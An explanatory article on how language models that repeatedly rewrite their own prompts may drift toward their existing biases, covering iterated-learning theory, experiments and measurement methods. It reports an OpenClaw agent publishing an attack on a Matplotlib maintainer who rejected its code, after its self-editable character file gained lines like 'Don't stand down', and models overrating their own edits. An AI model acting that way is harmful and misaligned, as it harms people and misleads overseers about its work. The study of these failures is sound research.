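# Drift and bias when language models repeatedly revise their own prompts

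## How a model revises its own prompts, and what drift means

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer a good deal, so people who build things with these models spend much effort rewording prompts, and some now have the models do it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) judged the leading models competent at writing prompts for themselves and for each other, which he had doubted a year earlier, but he called this judgment a hunch.

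A language model can write a prompt, read the output it produces, and revise the prompt, repeating this for dozens of rounds without anyone reading the intermediate versions. These rounds may move the model's answers toward whatever it already tended to say, while the final text looks like the result of careful work. This would matter on any contested question, but particularly on the question of what AI systems can do, because people base plans on the answers and language models now write some of those answers.

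### Prompts and system prompts

A prompt usually has several parts, which *PromptPrism* (2025), a classification of prompts, sorts by role: system, user, assistant (the model's side of the conversation) and tools. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system prompt as instructions that apply throughout a conversation and override any conflicting message. In one of the paper's test cases, the system prompt restricts an assistant to writing sales emails, and a user asks for an email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. A model that follows its system prompt declines. Models learn this order of precedence in training but often fail to apply it. When they do apply it, one edit to a system prompt affects every later conversation, including those on subjects nobody considered when making the edit.

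Some software in everyday use lets the model make such edits. OpenClaw runs language models as agents that act through tools such as email and code repositories. Its *SOUL.md template* describes the agent's character and ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve." It also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw includes the file in the system prompt at every turn. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one user opened the file that his agent kept about him and found a "strategic decision filter" that he had never dictated, though he thought it fitted.

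### The steps of a loop

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) built a minimal loop in which six commercial models were given tools for editing their own system prompts. He ran the experiment 54 times, each time with a blank seed prompt, which is the prompt a loop starts from.

In each round, the model reads the current system prompt and drafts a replacement. It starts test conversations with a copy of itself that runs on the draft, asks questions it wrote, reads the replies and writes an evaluation. If the evaluation is favourable, the model commits the draft; otherwise it abandons the draft and begins another. A committed draft becomes the current prompt for the next round, which also receives a handover note on what changed and why. The run ends when the model declares that no further change would help, or after a maximum number of rounds, which Stroganov normally set at 20.

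Most loops contain these steps in some order: run the prompt, read the output, criticise it, rewrite the prompt, keep or reject the new version, and stop. They differ in who writes the new prompt, chooses the questions that test it, judges the results and decides when to stop. In Stroganov's loop, the model does all of this. In one version of the experiment, he told it to create "a better version of yourself" and let it decide what "better" meant.

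### Revising an answer, revising to a score, revising freely

The term "self-improvement" covers methods that give a model very different amounts of control. In the best-known one, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it and then used the feedback to rewrite the answer, for up to four rounds. The researchers wrote the instructions for each step, and the model never changed them. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but mathematics scores hardly changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. Much of the problem was the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case was "everything looks good" for 94% of instances of the mathematics problems. The gains grew to 5% or more when an external source could tell the model that its current answer was wrong.

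A poor revision of a prompt affects every answer the prompt goes on to produce, so the source of the verdict matters more than it does when a model revises a single answer. In methods such as OPRO and Promptbreeder, a model proposes new wordings, and software runs each one on questions with known answers and uses the results to choose which to keep. This measure is an outside score, meaning that the revising model does not produce it. Outside scores have faults too, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes prompts that do well on a fixed test set and badly on anything new. But a wording that the model merely prefers gains nothing unless its answers also match the known ones.

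In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) revise prompts without an answer key. A model rewrites the prompt, a model answers three sample questions using the new wording, and a model compares those answers with the best ones so far. If the new answers win, the new prompt replaces the old one. The process repeats for ten rounds. They write that, without an outside signal, it guides prompts toward the model's "optimal understanding of the task". They consider this a strength, and it is one when the model understands the task well. If the model's understanding is biased, the same process would presumably guide prompts toward that bias.

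The researchers still chose the questions and the number of rounds. In their main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the answering and judging. In a strict self-revision loop, a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt that it will itself run on, based on its own evaluation of the results. Stroganov's experiment fits that description, and the work by Xiang and colleagues comes close.

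| Arrangement | Wording | Test questions | Verdict | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an answer (Madaan and colleagues) | Model words the answer; people wrote the prompts | None beyond the task itself | Model | Model, or a cap of four rounds |
| Revising a prompt against an outside score (OPRO, Promptbreeder) | Model | People, through a dataset | Answer key | Usually a preset budget |
| Revising a prompt by comparing outputs (Xiang and colleagues) | Model | People, through a dataset | Model | Ten rounds |
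| Revising a prompt freely (Stroganov) | Model | Model | Model | Model, or a cap of normally 20 rounds |

### Drift, directional bias and improvement

Drift is cumulative change in prompts or outputs over the rounds of a loop, in any direction and whether or not it affects quality. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* uses "prompt drift" in nearly this sense, for a series of edits that each seem innocuous but together change how a system behaves. *Drift No More?* (2025) instead uses "drift" for the gap between a model's replies and a chosen reference as a conversation goes on. In its experiments, that gap fluctuated around a steady level. But the experiments didn't involve rewriting prompts between turns, so they provide little evidence that drift would also level off when a model revises its own prompts.

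Directional bias is drift that moves systematically toward one conclusion without new evidence for it. A loop whose prompt changes in no consistent direction has drifted without being biased. The same is true of a loop that searches the literature between rounds, finds a strong new result and changes its prompt because of it.

Directional bias can take two easily confused forms, both of which start from a model's existing tendencies. A model's prior is the probability distribution over its possible answers before anyone gives it evidence or steers it. In a return to the prior, loops with different seed prompts end near the same favoured answer. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts an earlier mathematical result that chains of idealised learners, each taught by the one before, settle on the prior they share. In entrenchment, the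 model's current leaning grows stronger each round, wherever it began. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, define belief entrenchment as systematically updating in favour of existing leanings regardless of the evidence. By "belief" they mean only the confidence expressed in a model's output, so the definition does not depend on whether models believe anything.

Suppose that a model, asked plainly, puts the chance of some claim at 30%. One loop starts from a seed prompt that yields 10%, and another from a seed that yields 70%. If the loops return to the model's prior, both finish near 30%. If they entrench the seed's bias, the first falls toward 0% and the second rises toward 100%. A single loop would often not be enough to tell which is happening. If the prior were 90%, for example, a loop that rose from 70% to 88% would be consistent with both.

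It also fits a third explanation, that the claim is true and the model correctly inferred it. He et al. argue that no single case can show whether an update is justified or biased, so they look for a pattern across many questions.

Some drift may simply be improvement, because revised prompts are often better. Xiang and colleagues tested their finished prompts on five sets of questions with known answers, which the revising model had not used. GPT-4o-mini averaged 61.6 with no special prompt, 65.0 with the best hand-designed technique they tried and 66.9 with the revised prompts. So a loop can improve a prompt using only its own judgement, at least on tasks where an answer key can confirm the improvement. Stroganov's free loops did less well. He regenerated answers under old and new prompts and had the same model compare them blind. Some changes made the answers better, some made them worse,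 and many made no difference that the model could detect. For GPT-5.1, the new prompt won 3 of 18 comparisons and lost 8.

The number of rounds may matter too. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), models revised free-form answers over several rounds, and their early changes were often corrections while later ones were increasingly mistakes. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which answers first converged on something plausible, then drifted, then collapsed into repetition, needless complexity or confident defence of bad logic, depending on the task. Changes can also die down without the answer improving. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that models kept rewording their answers while the meaning changed less and less and wrong answers stayed wrong, which it calls "stable error". All of these studies concern answers, and prompts may or may not follow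 the same pattern.

Outside the laboratory, there is often no record of how a prompt changed. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article attacking him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026. The agent's character file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when either line had been added or changed. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the combative passages or whether the file drifted as the agent edited it. Some lines have human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like model output. He suspects a mixture, but an outsider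 cannot settle the question without a dated copy of every version.

### An invented example

The following invented prompts show how three rewrites could turn a neutral request to weigh evidence into one that presupposes the answer. The imaginary model reads only its own earlier outputs between rewrites, so it has no new evidence.

| Version | Prompt | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Assess whether current AI systems can automate AI research, and how far. Weigh the evidence for and against, and say how sure you are. | |
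| Rewrite 1 | Assess how far current AI systems can automate AI research. Weigh the strongest evidence, and say how sure you are. | Shorter; calls for better evidence |
| Rewrite 2 | Assess how fast AI systems are automating AI research. Weigh the strongest evidence of progress, and say how sure you are of the pace. | More specific; gives a measurable answer |
| Rewrite 3 | Explain what is driving the rapid automation of AI research. Use the strongest evidence of progress, and say when it will be complete. | More decisive; earlier answers hedged |

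The first rewrite drops "whether" and "for and against", but this does little harm yet because "how far" still allows the answer "hardly at all". The second does the most damage. It changes "can automate" to "are automating", which treats the disputed claim as a fact, and "how far" to "how fast". It also adds the words "of progress", which exclude failed attempts from the evidence, and limits the request for a statement of confidence to the pace. By the third rewrite, "assess has become "explain", "rapid" has been added, and "when it will be complete" presupposes completion, so the main question left open is the date.

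A competent editor might give any of the reasons in the right-hand column, and a reviewer who saw only two consecutive versions might well approve the change. The slant becomes clear when the last prompt is compared with the seed. A model with the opposite tendency could just as easily have drifted toward "explain why AI research continues to resist automation".

Real edits can be as small as these invented ones. In one of Stroganov's runs, Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list in its prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward". In another, GPT-4o changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", kept the structure, and reported a significant improvement. These edits changed emphasis and tone but, unlike the invented ones, did not commit the model to a conclusion about a disputed fact.

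That leaves open whether these loops move toward one conclusion or only wander. If they do move toward one, an observer needs a way to distinguish that movement from the model getting better at its task, especially on questions that have no answer key. A bias in a prompt matters in practice only if it reaches the finished text, so another open question is whether it carries through to the assessments of AI that people read and act on.

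## Why repeated revision could lead back to what the model already believes

People learn a language from others who once learned it the same way, so learners' small preferences might shape the language as they pass it on. Researchers call this process iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) describes a chain in which each learner sees some data, such as a set of utterances, and infers a hypothesis about the language that produced them. The learner then uses that hypothesis to produce new data, which is all the next learner sees.

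A prompt loop has a similar structure. The view expressed in the prompt corresponds to the hypothesis, and the outputs the model reads before rewriting the prompt correspond to the data. The match is loose, but the idealised version explains why a loop might move in a consistent direction.

### A chain of ideal learners

Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners follow Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating on evidence. Every learner has the same prior, P(h), for each hypothesis h. P(d|h) is the chance of seeing data d if h is true. After seeing d, the learner gives h a new probability, called the posterior:

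P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(d) is the chance of seeing d averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis.

The learner then chooses a hypothesis. In the simplest case it samples from the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten. Language models do something similar when they pick words at random in proportion to their probability.

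If one learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability, the next learner will too. The first learner produces data d with probability P(d), and the second, on seeing d, adopts h with probability P(h|d). Adding up over all possible data gives the second learner's overall chance of adopting h:

Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = Σ P(d|h) × P(h) = P(h) × Σ P(d|h) = P(h)

The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. A distribution that reproduces itself this way is called stationary. A chain moves toward its stationary distribution from any starting point if it can get from every hypothesis to every other and does not cycle among them in a fixed order.

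Suppose the learners are deciding whether a method works, and they all start with a prior of 0.7 that it does. A learner who thinks it works writes a favourable report with probability 0.8, and a learner who thinks it doesn't writes one with probability 0.2. Each learner reads only one report, written by the previous learner.

After a favourable report, the posterior probability that the method works is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.903. After an unfavourable one, it is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.368. If the first learner in the chain thinks the method does not work, the next learner concludes that it does with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or 0.475. Repeating the calculation gives the probability for each later round.

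| Rounds completed | Chance of "works", starting from "does not work" | Chance of "works", starting from "works" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.796 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.703 |

Both chains approach a 0.7 probability of "works", although neither includes a test of the method. The prior affects every round, while the starting view is used only once. Individual chains keep switching between the two views, with 70% of them at "works" at any given time.

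The chain changes more slowly when each learner passes on more information. If each learner reads ten reports by the previous one, it can usually tell what that learner thought. The chance of moving from "does not work" to "works" in the first round then falls from 0.475 to 0.038, and the share holding "works" takes about 20 rounds to reach 0.47, though it still eventually settles at 0.7. If the reports revealed the previous learner's view without error, the view would never change.

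Experiments with people support the general prediction. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), participants learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and these chains of participants settled on the learners' own biases. Guo, Wu and Yiu recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) that the chains reached rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship they began with.

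### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could instead always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Suppose the prior for "works" is 0.85. Even after an unfavourable report, the posterior for "works" is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12), or 0.586, so every learner concludes that the method works, whichever report it receives. The chain therefore amplifies the bias rather than just returning to it, since 100% of learners adopt a hypothesis whose prior was 0.85. "Works" has become an attractor, a state in which chains settle from many starting points.

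Picking the likeliest hypothesis does not always have this effect. With a prior of 0.7, an unfavourable report makes "does not work" the likelier view, so each learner agrees with the report it reads. The chain then spends half its time on each view, as it would with a prior of 0.6. Griffiths and Kalish show that the favoured hypothesis takes over completely once its prior exceeds one minus the error rate of the data, which is 0.8 in this example.

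The prior has more influence when the data are uninformative. Suppose half of all reports would read the same under either hypothesis. A learner who receives one of these cannot use it to choose between them, and so adopts the hypothesis the prior favours. The formula in Griffiths and Kalish then gives "works" a long-run share of 0.86, whether its prior is 0.6 or 0.75. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, similarly conclude that passing a language from learner to learner can magnify weak biases.

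### What outside evidence changes

So far the learners have had only each other's reports. Suppose the method does not work, and each learner also runs one trial of it per round. Learners still have a prior of 0.7 that the method works and sample from their posteriors. A trial has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, compared with 80% if the method worked, so it is as informative as a report. The long-run share of learners who think the method works falls from 0.70 to 0.50, or to 0.12 with five trials per round.

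With one trial per round, half the learners still hold the wrong view no matter how long the chain runs. Each trial affects later learners only through a single report, so most of its information is lost within a few rounds. If the learners passed on all the trial records, the evidence would accumulate and the wrong view would eventually disappear. A prompt loop that searches for evidence in every round but keeps only the rewritten prompt could lose information in the same way.

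Beppu and Griffiths (2009) studied this problem using mathematics and an experiment with people, according to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. Knowledge did not build up over the generations when learners could only watch earlier learners' behaviour, but it did when they could pass on how plausible the different hypotheses were. The study offers limited support because *Cultural ratcheting results primarily from semantic compression* identifies an error in its mathematical model and offers another explanation of the experiment.

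Feedback on how well a solution works does not necessarily remove a bias. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, 1,250 people searched for better virtual technologies, each starting from a solution inherited from earlier participants. They received this feedback on their attempts, but chains of participants still ended with worse solutions in environments that did not suit human biases.

### Tests with language models

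*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* ran such chains on GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a random age up to the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from that age. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task and estimated that the chains converged after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task. They also used the method on speculative questions, including when superhuman AI might arrive.

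In the coin-flipping task in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models*, the chains began with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and most ended with predictions near 0% or 100%. The researchers attribute this to a U-shaped prior, in which extreme values are more likely than middle ones. People show the same pattern. A return to the prior can therefore send individual chains from the middle to opposite extremes, which could be mistaken for entrenchment.

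The researchers assumed that the chains would end at GPT-4's prior, but they could not observe that prior directly. As a partial check, they used the chains' results to predict GPT-4's separate judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 when they assumed that all values were equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.26 under the same assumption. This is weak evidence that the chains had found the right prior.

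In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) added a filtering phase, in which each learner tries its hypothesis on a task and rules out hypotheses that fail before passing anything on. They argue that if learners pick the most likely hypothesis, the chain settles on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter. This assumes, among other things, that each learner sees enough data, and the amount matters a good deal. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.7, learners who read one report never settle, while those who read very many mostly copy the view they started with.

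The main experiment used a puzzle with five objects and a light. Under each rule, every object either turns the light on, does not, or has an undetermined effect, which makes 243 possible rules. A model read some examples, inferred a rule and used it to write examples for the next round. Over the rounds, the probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one rule.

Ren and colleagues then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. The sentence had no bearing on the puzzle, but it made the models more likely to propose rules that listed the screen as "off". When the examples gave little evidence against the bias, five of the six strengths tested grew over the rounds until almost all the probability was on "off". The bias spread less easily when the examples were more informative.

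They also tested whether checking the rules would help. Without a check, the final rules explained between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight starting examples on average, depending on the model. When the models checked their own rules, the average rose to between 6.6 and 7.0, although one of the four models could not follow the instructions. When an outside program checked the rules instead, the average rose for every model, to between 6.5 and 7.7.

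The outside check did not reduce the planted bias in any of the four models. The share of runs that ended with the screen "off" ranged from 20% to 90% without the check and from 30% to 100% with it. The researchers treated the bias as useful in this experiment and wanted it to survive. They had chosen starting examples that fitted both a rule with the screen "off" and a rule with a different entry for the screen, so the check could not distinguish between the two rules. The same could happen when an answer key guides prompt revision. Prompts that pass may still differ on questions the key does not cover, and the model's prior can determine how they handle those questions.

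In another of their experiments, models wrote 20 acronyms per round after reading the previous 20. When half of the first batch spelled common words, 96% of the last batch did. When the researchers passed on only uncommon ones, the final share was between 22% and 50%, depending on the first batch. When they passed on a random selection from all the acronyms so far, it was between 60% and 96%, so reducing the amount of text was not enough. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all old now, and the effects may differ in size for current models.

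Bias also need not grow steadily. Guo and colleagues trained two models on their own outputs for ten rounds and measured how systematically the form of a sentence matched its meaning. When the outputs were not filtered, the score rose to 0.47 in the first three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the text that did best on outside tasks sustained the score, but keeping a random selection did not. Their experiment changed the models' internal parameters, so it applies to prompt revision only by analogy.

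### How well prompt revision fits the theory

Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Ren and colleagues accept that their experiments break some of the assumptions behind their proof, but Guo and colleagues cite research in which learners that did not use Bayes' rule showed the same general pattern. There is therefore some reason to expect repeated revision to drift toward a model's existing tendencies, but not to expect it to end at the exact probabilities in the model's prior.

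Ideal learners also draw every conclusion that their data allow, so the theory doesn't account for improvement from thinking again. A language model's second look, however, can bring out knowledge that its first answer failed to use, which may be part of why Xiang and colleagues got better prompts without an answer key.

In most loops, the model can see the old prompt as well as its outputs. It can copy anything it sees no reason to change, which makes the loop resemble the chain with ten reports per round, or an even slower one. The seed prompt might still dominate when the loop stops. The ten-report chain would have moved only from 0 to 0.47 in 20 rounds, Stroganov's usual cap.

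Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, uses the term bottleneck for the limited data each learner sees. Regular patterns survive because learners can reconstruct them from a few examples, but arbitrary details survive only if each learner sees them. If a model had to rewrite a prompt from its outputs alone, it would presumably lose unusual instructions first. A request to list failed attempts, for instance, could disappear after one round in which the outputs happened to contain none. Showing the model several earlier versions could prevent that, but the loop would then fit the theory less closely. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that the outcome no longer simply matches the prior when learners learn from several predecessors.

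A more serious difference is that ideal learners begin every round with the same prior, whereas a model running on its own revised prompt begins with whatever leaning the last revision gave it. It may then treat text it wrote under that leaning as evidence for it, which entrenches the leaning. Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, writes an argument for it, and counts the argument as if it were an independent favourable report from the earlier example. Its confidence rises to 86%, and a second argument raises it to 96%. A model that began at 40% and wrote arguments against the claim would fall to 14% and then 4%.

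In many loops, the model also writes more than one draft and keeps the one it prefers. In the original example, with a prior of 0.7, suppose each learner samples two conclusions and, if they differ, keeps the one the prior favours. The long-run share for "works" then rises from 0.70 to 0.89. Two drafts are therefore enough to amplify the bias substantially, provided the judge shares the writer's bias.

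Several predictions seem likely to hold despite these differences. Drift should be greatest where the outputs provide little evidence either way, as is often the case on contested questions, and smallest where each round brings in new evidence that remains available in later rounds. Selection by a judge that shares the writer's bias should strengthen that bias, and a check should correct only what it tests. Running a loop for more rounds without new evidence is not in itself a reason to trust its conclusion more.

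The theory is much less useful for predicting whether loops with opposite seed prompts will converge. They should tend to if the model judges the outputs afresh in every round. They could stay apart for a long time if it copies most of the old prompt, and they could move further apart if it treats its own text as evidence.

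## How drift is measured

The simplest measurements of drift record how much the prompt text changed. They can't always distinguish a loop that is settling on one answer from one that is only rearranging its wording, because both can produce the same number of edited prompts. Showing a directional bias is harder because the observer also needs to know what the text favours and what the model would have favoured without the loop.

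### How much the text changed

Prompt length is easy to record, but it can stay steady while much of the wording changes. In Stroganov's longest run, GPT-4o went through 101 versions of its prompt. For most of the run, the length stayed between 200 and 300 words, while about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new.

Jaccard similarity picks up this turnover. It is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

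J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A similarity of 1 means two versions use the same vocabulary, and 0 means they share no words. For the invented prompts about AI research, the similarity between each version and the next is 0.81, 0.61 and 0.29, so the last rewrite looks like the biggest change, although the one before it did the most damage. The measure is also unaffected by word order and repetition. When Grok-4 added "health literacy" to its prompt, the similarity to the previous version was 1.00, presumably because both words already appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

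Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two embeddings, tends to give high values even for unrelated texts. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) therefore converts these values to a scale fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs, and compares each text with both the previous one and the first.

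Comparing each version only with the one before it can underestimate the total change. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times, with instructions to preserve its meaning exactly. Consecutive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, but similarity to the original settled near 0.75. When the model was instead told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2.

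Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it settles in one region of meaning, oscillatory if it cycles among several, and exploratory if it never settles. Tacheny groups consecutive texts into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on how much spread the analyst allows within each one. The rewriting loop had five clusters at the strictest setting, two at a looser one and one at the loosest. Tacheny also calls the centre of a cluster an attractor, but we cannot tell from a single run whether loops from other starting points would end there.

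None of these measures shows the direction of drift. A prompt that moves toward confidence in AI can get the same score as one that moves toward scepticism, and two prompts that differ by a single "not" may have similar embeddings.

### Which way the text moved

Measuring the direction of drift requires rating what the text favours. On a yes-or-no question, the rating can be a probability. Models' own confidence figures are often unreliable, so He et al. had GPT-4o read another model's reasoning and assign a probability to each step.

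They instruct the judge to give its own probability after reading each step, "as an independent third-party observer", but the aim is to measure the view that the text expresses. The scores may therefore mix the model's stance with the judge's opinion of the question.

A more detailed method is to code individual statements. For prompts that models wrote to make themselves happier, Stroganov had a model split each prompt into separate statements before it saw any categories. A model then labelled each statement as moving toward something valued or away from something unwanted. On a contested question, the labels could be "for" and "against", and the balance would be:

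(F − A) / (F + A)

F and A are the numbers of statements for and against, so the result runs from −1 to 1. Readers can trace every label to a passage, which makes mistakes easier to find. Counting keywords takes less work but is less accurate. For example, Stroganov's search for "harm" also matched "harmonize".

Coders who label each statement in a prompt for slant miss what a revision has removed. The first invented rewrite, for example, dropped "for and against" but added no slanted statement for them to find. A slanted prompt may also have little effect on the answers, and an innocuous edit may have a large one. A test should therefore rate the answers as well as the prompt.

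### Distance from the unprompted baseline

A rating of 65% means little until it is compared with what the same model answers when asked plainly, with no self-written prompt. If s is the stance rating, the movement toward this unprompted baseline is:

|s(start) − s(baseline)| − |s(end) − s(baseline)|

A positive result means the loop ended closer to the baseline than it began. The baseline depends on the wording of the question and varies from one answer to the next, so it should be an average over several wordings and many answers.

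Stroganov used a baseline of this kind for values. He asked each model three neutral questions about what it cares about, each twice, and recorded which of 14 groups of value words appeared in the answers. He compared these with the groups that appeared in the models' final prompts. For all five models he could test, the final prompts were closer to the model's own baseline than to those of the other models, though by only 0.03 to 0.17 in Jaccard similarity. The measure was coarse, since a typical baseline contained 11 to 13 of the 14 groups. All the loops had started from a blank prompt, so the result does not show whether they returned to the baseline or never left it.

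### Whether the answers got better

A change of stance might come with a real improvement, so quality has to be tested separately. In Stroganov's blind comparisons of answers under old and new prompts, the judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if the same answer won both times.

Swapping the order of the answers matters because judges often favour an answer for its position. GPT-4o reversed its verdict after the swap in all 20 of its comparisons, which a judge guessing at random would do about once in a million attempts. It must have been responding to position, and the differences between the answers were too small to outweigh this.

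Swapping the order of the answers does not remove random noise from the judging. A judge that guessed at random would still choose the same answer in both orders half the time, and those verdicts would count. Stroganov also generated only one answer for each prompt, so a prompt could win because that answer happened to be good. Generating several answers per prompt and judging each pair several times would reduce both problems, but a judge that shares the reviser's bias could still prefer the more slanted answer.

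### How far self-evaluation is inflated

Where the true quality of an answer is known, the judge itself can be tested. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define two statistics for a model that rates its own work. The first is the mean bias:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's expected scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

A positive value means the model overrates its own output on average. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second revision of a translation a perfect score of 0, while a human gave it −11, so GPT-4's score was 11 points too high.

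A mean of zero can still hide a problem. Suppose a model underrates three answers by one point each and overrates a fourth by three. The errors cancel, but a loop that keeps its highest-rated draft will tend to keep the overrated one. Distance skewness measures this kind of asymmetry. If x is the error in each rating, and the sums run over all pairs of errors, including each error paired with itself:

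dSkew = 1 − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ|

Distance skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 when they all have the same nonzero value. In the example with four answers, it is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. It has no sign, so a model that underrates everything by five points scores 1, as does one that overrates everything by five points. Readers also need the mean bias to tell which direction the errors go.

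For mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues took the true score from an answer key. For translations, they mostly used software that compares a translation with a reference version, and had a graduate student score 50 examples as a check. Forecasts about AI have no reference answer until events settle them, and some disputes about AI capabilities may never be resolved as clearly.

### The martingale test

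The martingale test does not need the true answer. It rests on a property of rational updating: if someone expects further thought to make them more confident in a claim, they should already be more confident. For a belief b, the expected change is therefore zero:

E[Δb | b] = 0

In the earlier example, a learner with a prior of 0.7 moved to 0.903 after a favourable report and to 0.368 after an unfavourable one. The learner expects a favourable report with probability 0.62, so its average belief afterwards is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368, which is 0.7, the same as its prior. The belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but a fall would be larger.

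He and colleagues turn this property into a score. They record the starting belief and the change in belief for many questions, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score:

β₁ = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, the slope should be zero too, apart from sampling error. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which indicates entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move closer together, as they would if they were returning to the prior.

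The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers ran the models with no system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and with a prompt that told them to argue only for their existing view.

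With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so at 0.103, beliefs of 10% and 90% would move about 8 points further apart each step. The slopes were less consistent when models reasoned by debate instead. On forecasting questions, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none was clearly different from zero, but on paper decisions all 18 were positive.

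The critical-thinking prompt hardly helped. Across all tests, the average slope was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no system prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling a model to doubt its own view may also be a weak safeguard when models revise their own prompts, although the models in these tests were reasoning about questions, not rewriting prompts.

He and colleagues compared the score with accuracy to check that it measures something harmful. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Combinations with slopes further from zero tended to forecast worse. For step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with one slightly above. They did not find this relationship for paper decisions, and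 they attribute this to noise in the decisions themselves.

Sound reasoning can also produce a positive slope. A sound reasoner expects no change in its beliefs on average, but that expectation can be wrong if it misjudges how much it knows. If a model's first answers are too close to 50%, sound reasoning will raise those above 50% and lower those below it. The link between positive slopes and worse forecasts is evidence against this explanation for these models, but a new test would have to check again.

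A negative slope can also be an artefact of random error in the ratings. If the first rating of a belief is too high, the next will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. Suppose true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10. If no beliefs change, the expected slope is −100 / (400 + 100), or −0.2.

The slope does not detect a bias that shifts every belief by the same amount. If all beliefs rise by 15 points, whatever their starting values, the slope is zero. An analyst should therefore report the average change alongside the slope.

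### Opposed seeds: an invented example

Starting loops from opposite positions gives a more direct test of whether they return to the prior. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that AI systems will pass some milestone by a given date. One seed prompt leads to a forecast of 20% and another to 80%. After ten rounds of revision, the forecasts are 55% and 65%. Both have moved toward 60%, the model's forecast when asked plainly.

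The gap between the loops has shrunk from 60 points to 10. The low loop rose by 35 points and the high one fell by 15, so the slope of change on starting value is (−15 − 35) / (80 − 20), or about −0.83. The line through these two points gives zero change at a starting value of 62%, close to the baseline, which is the pattern of a return to the prior.

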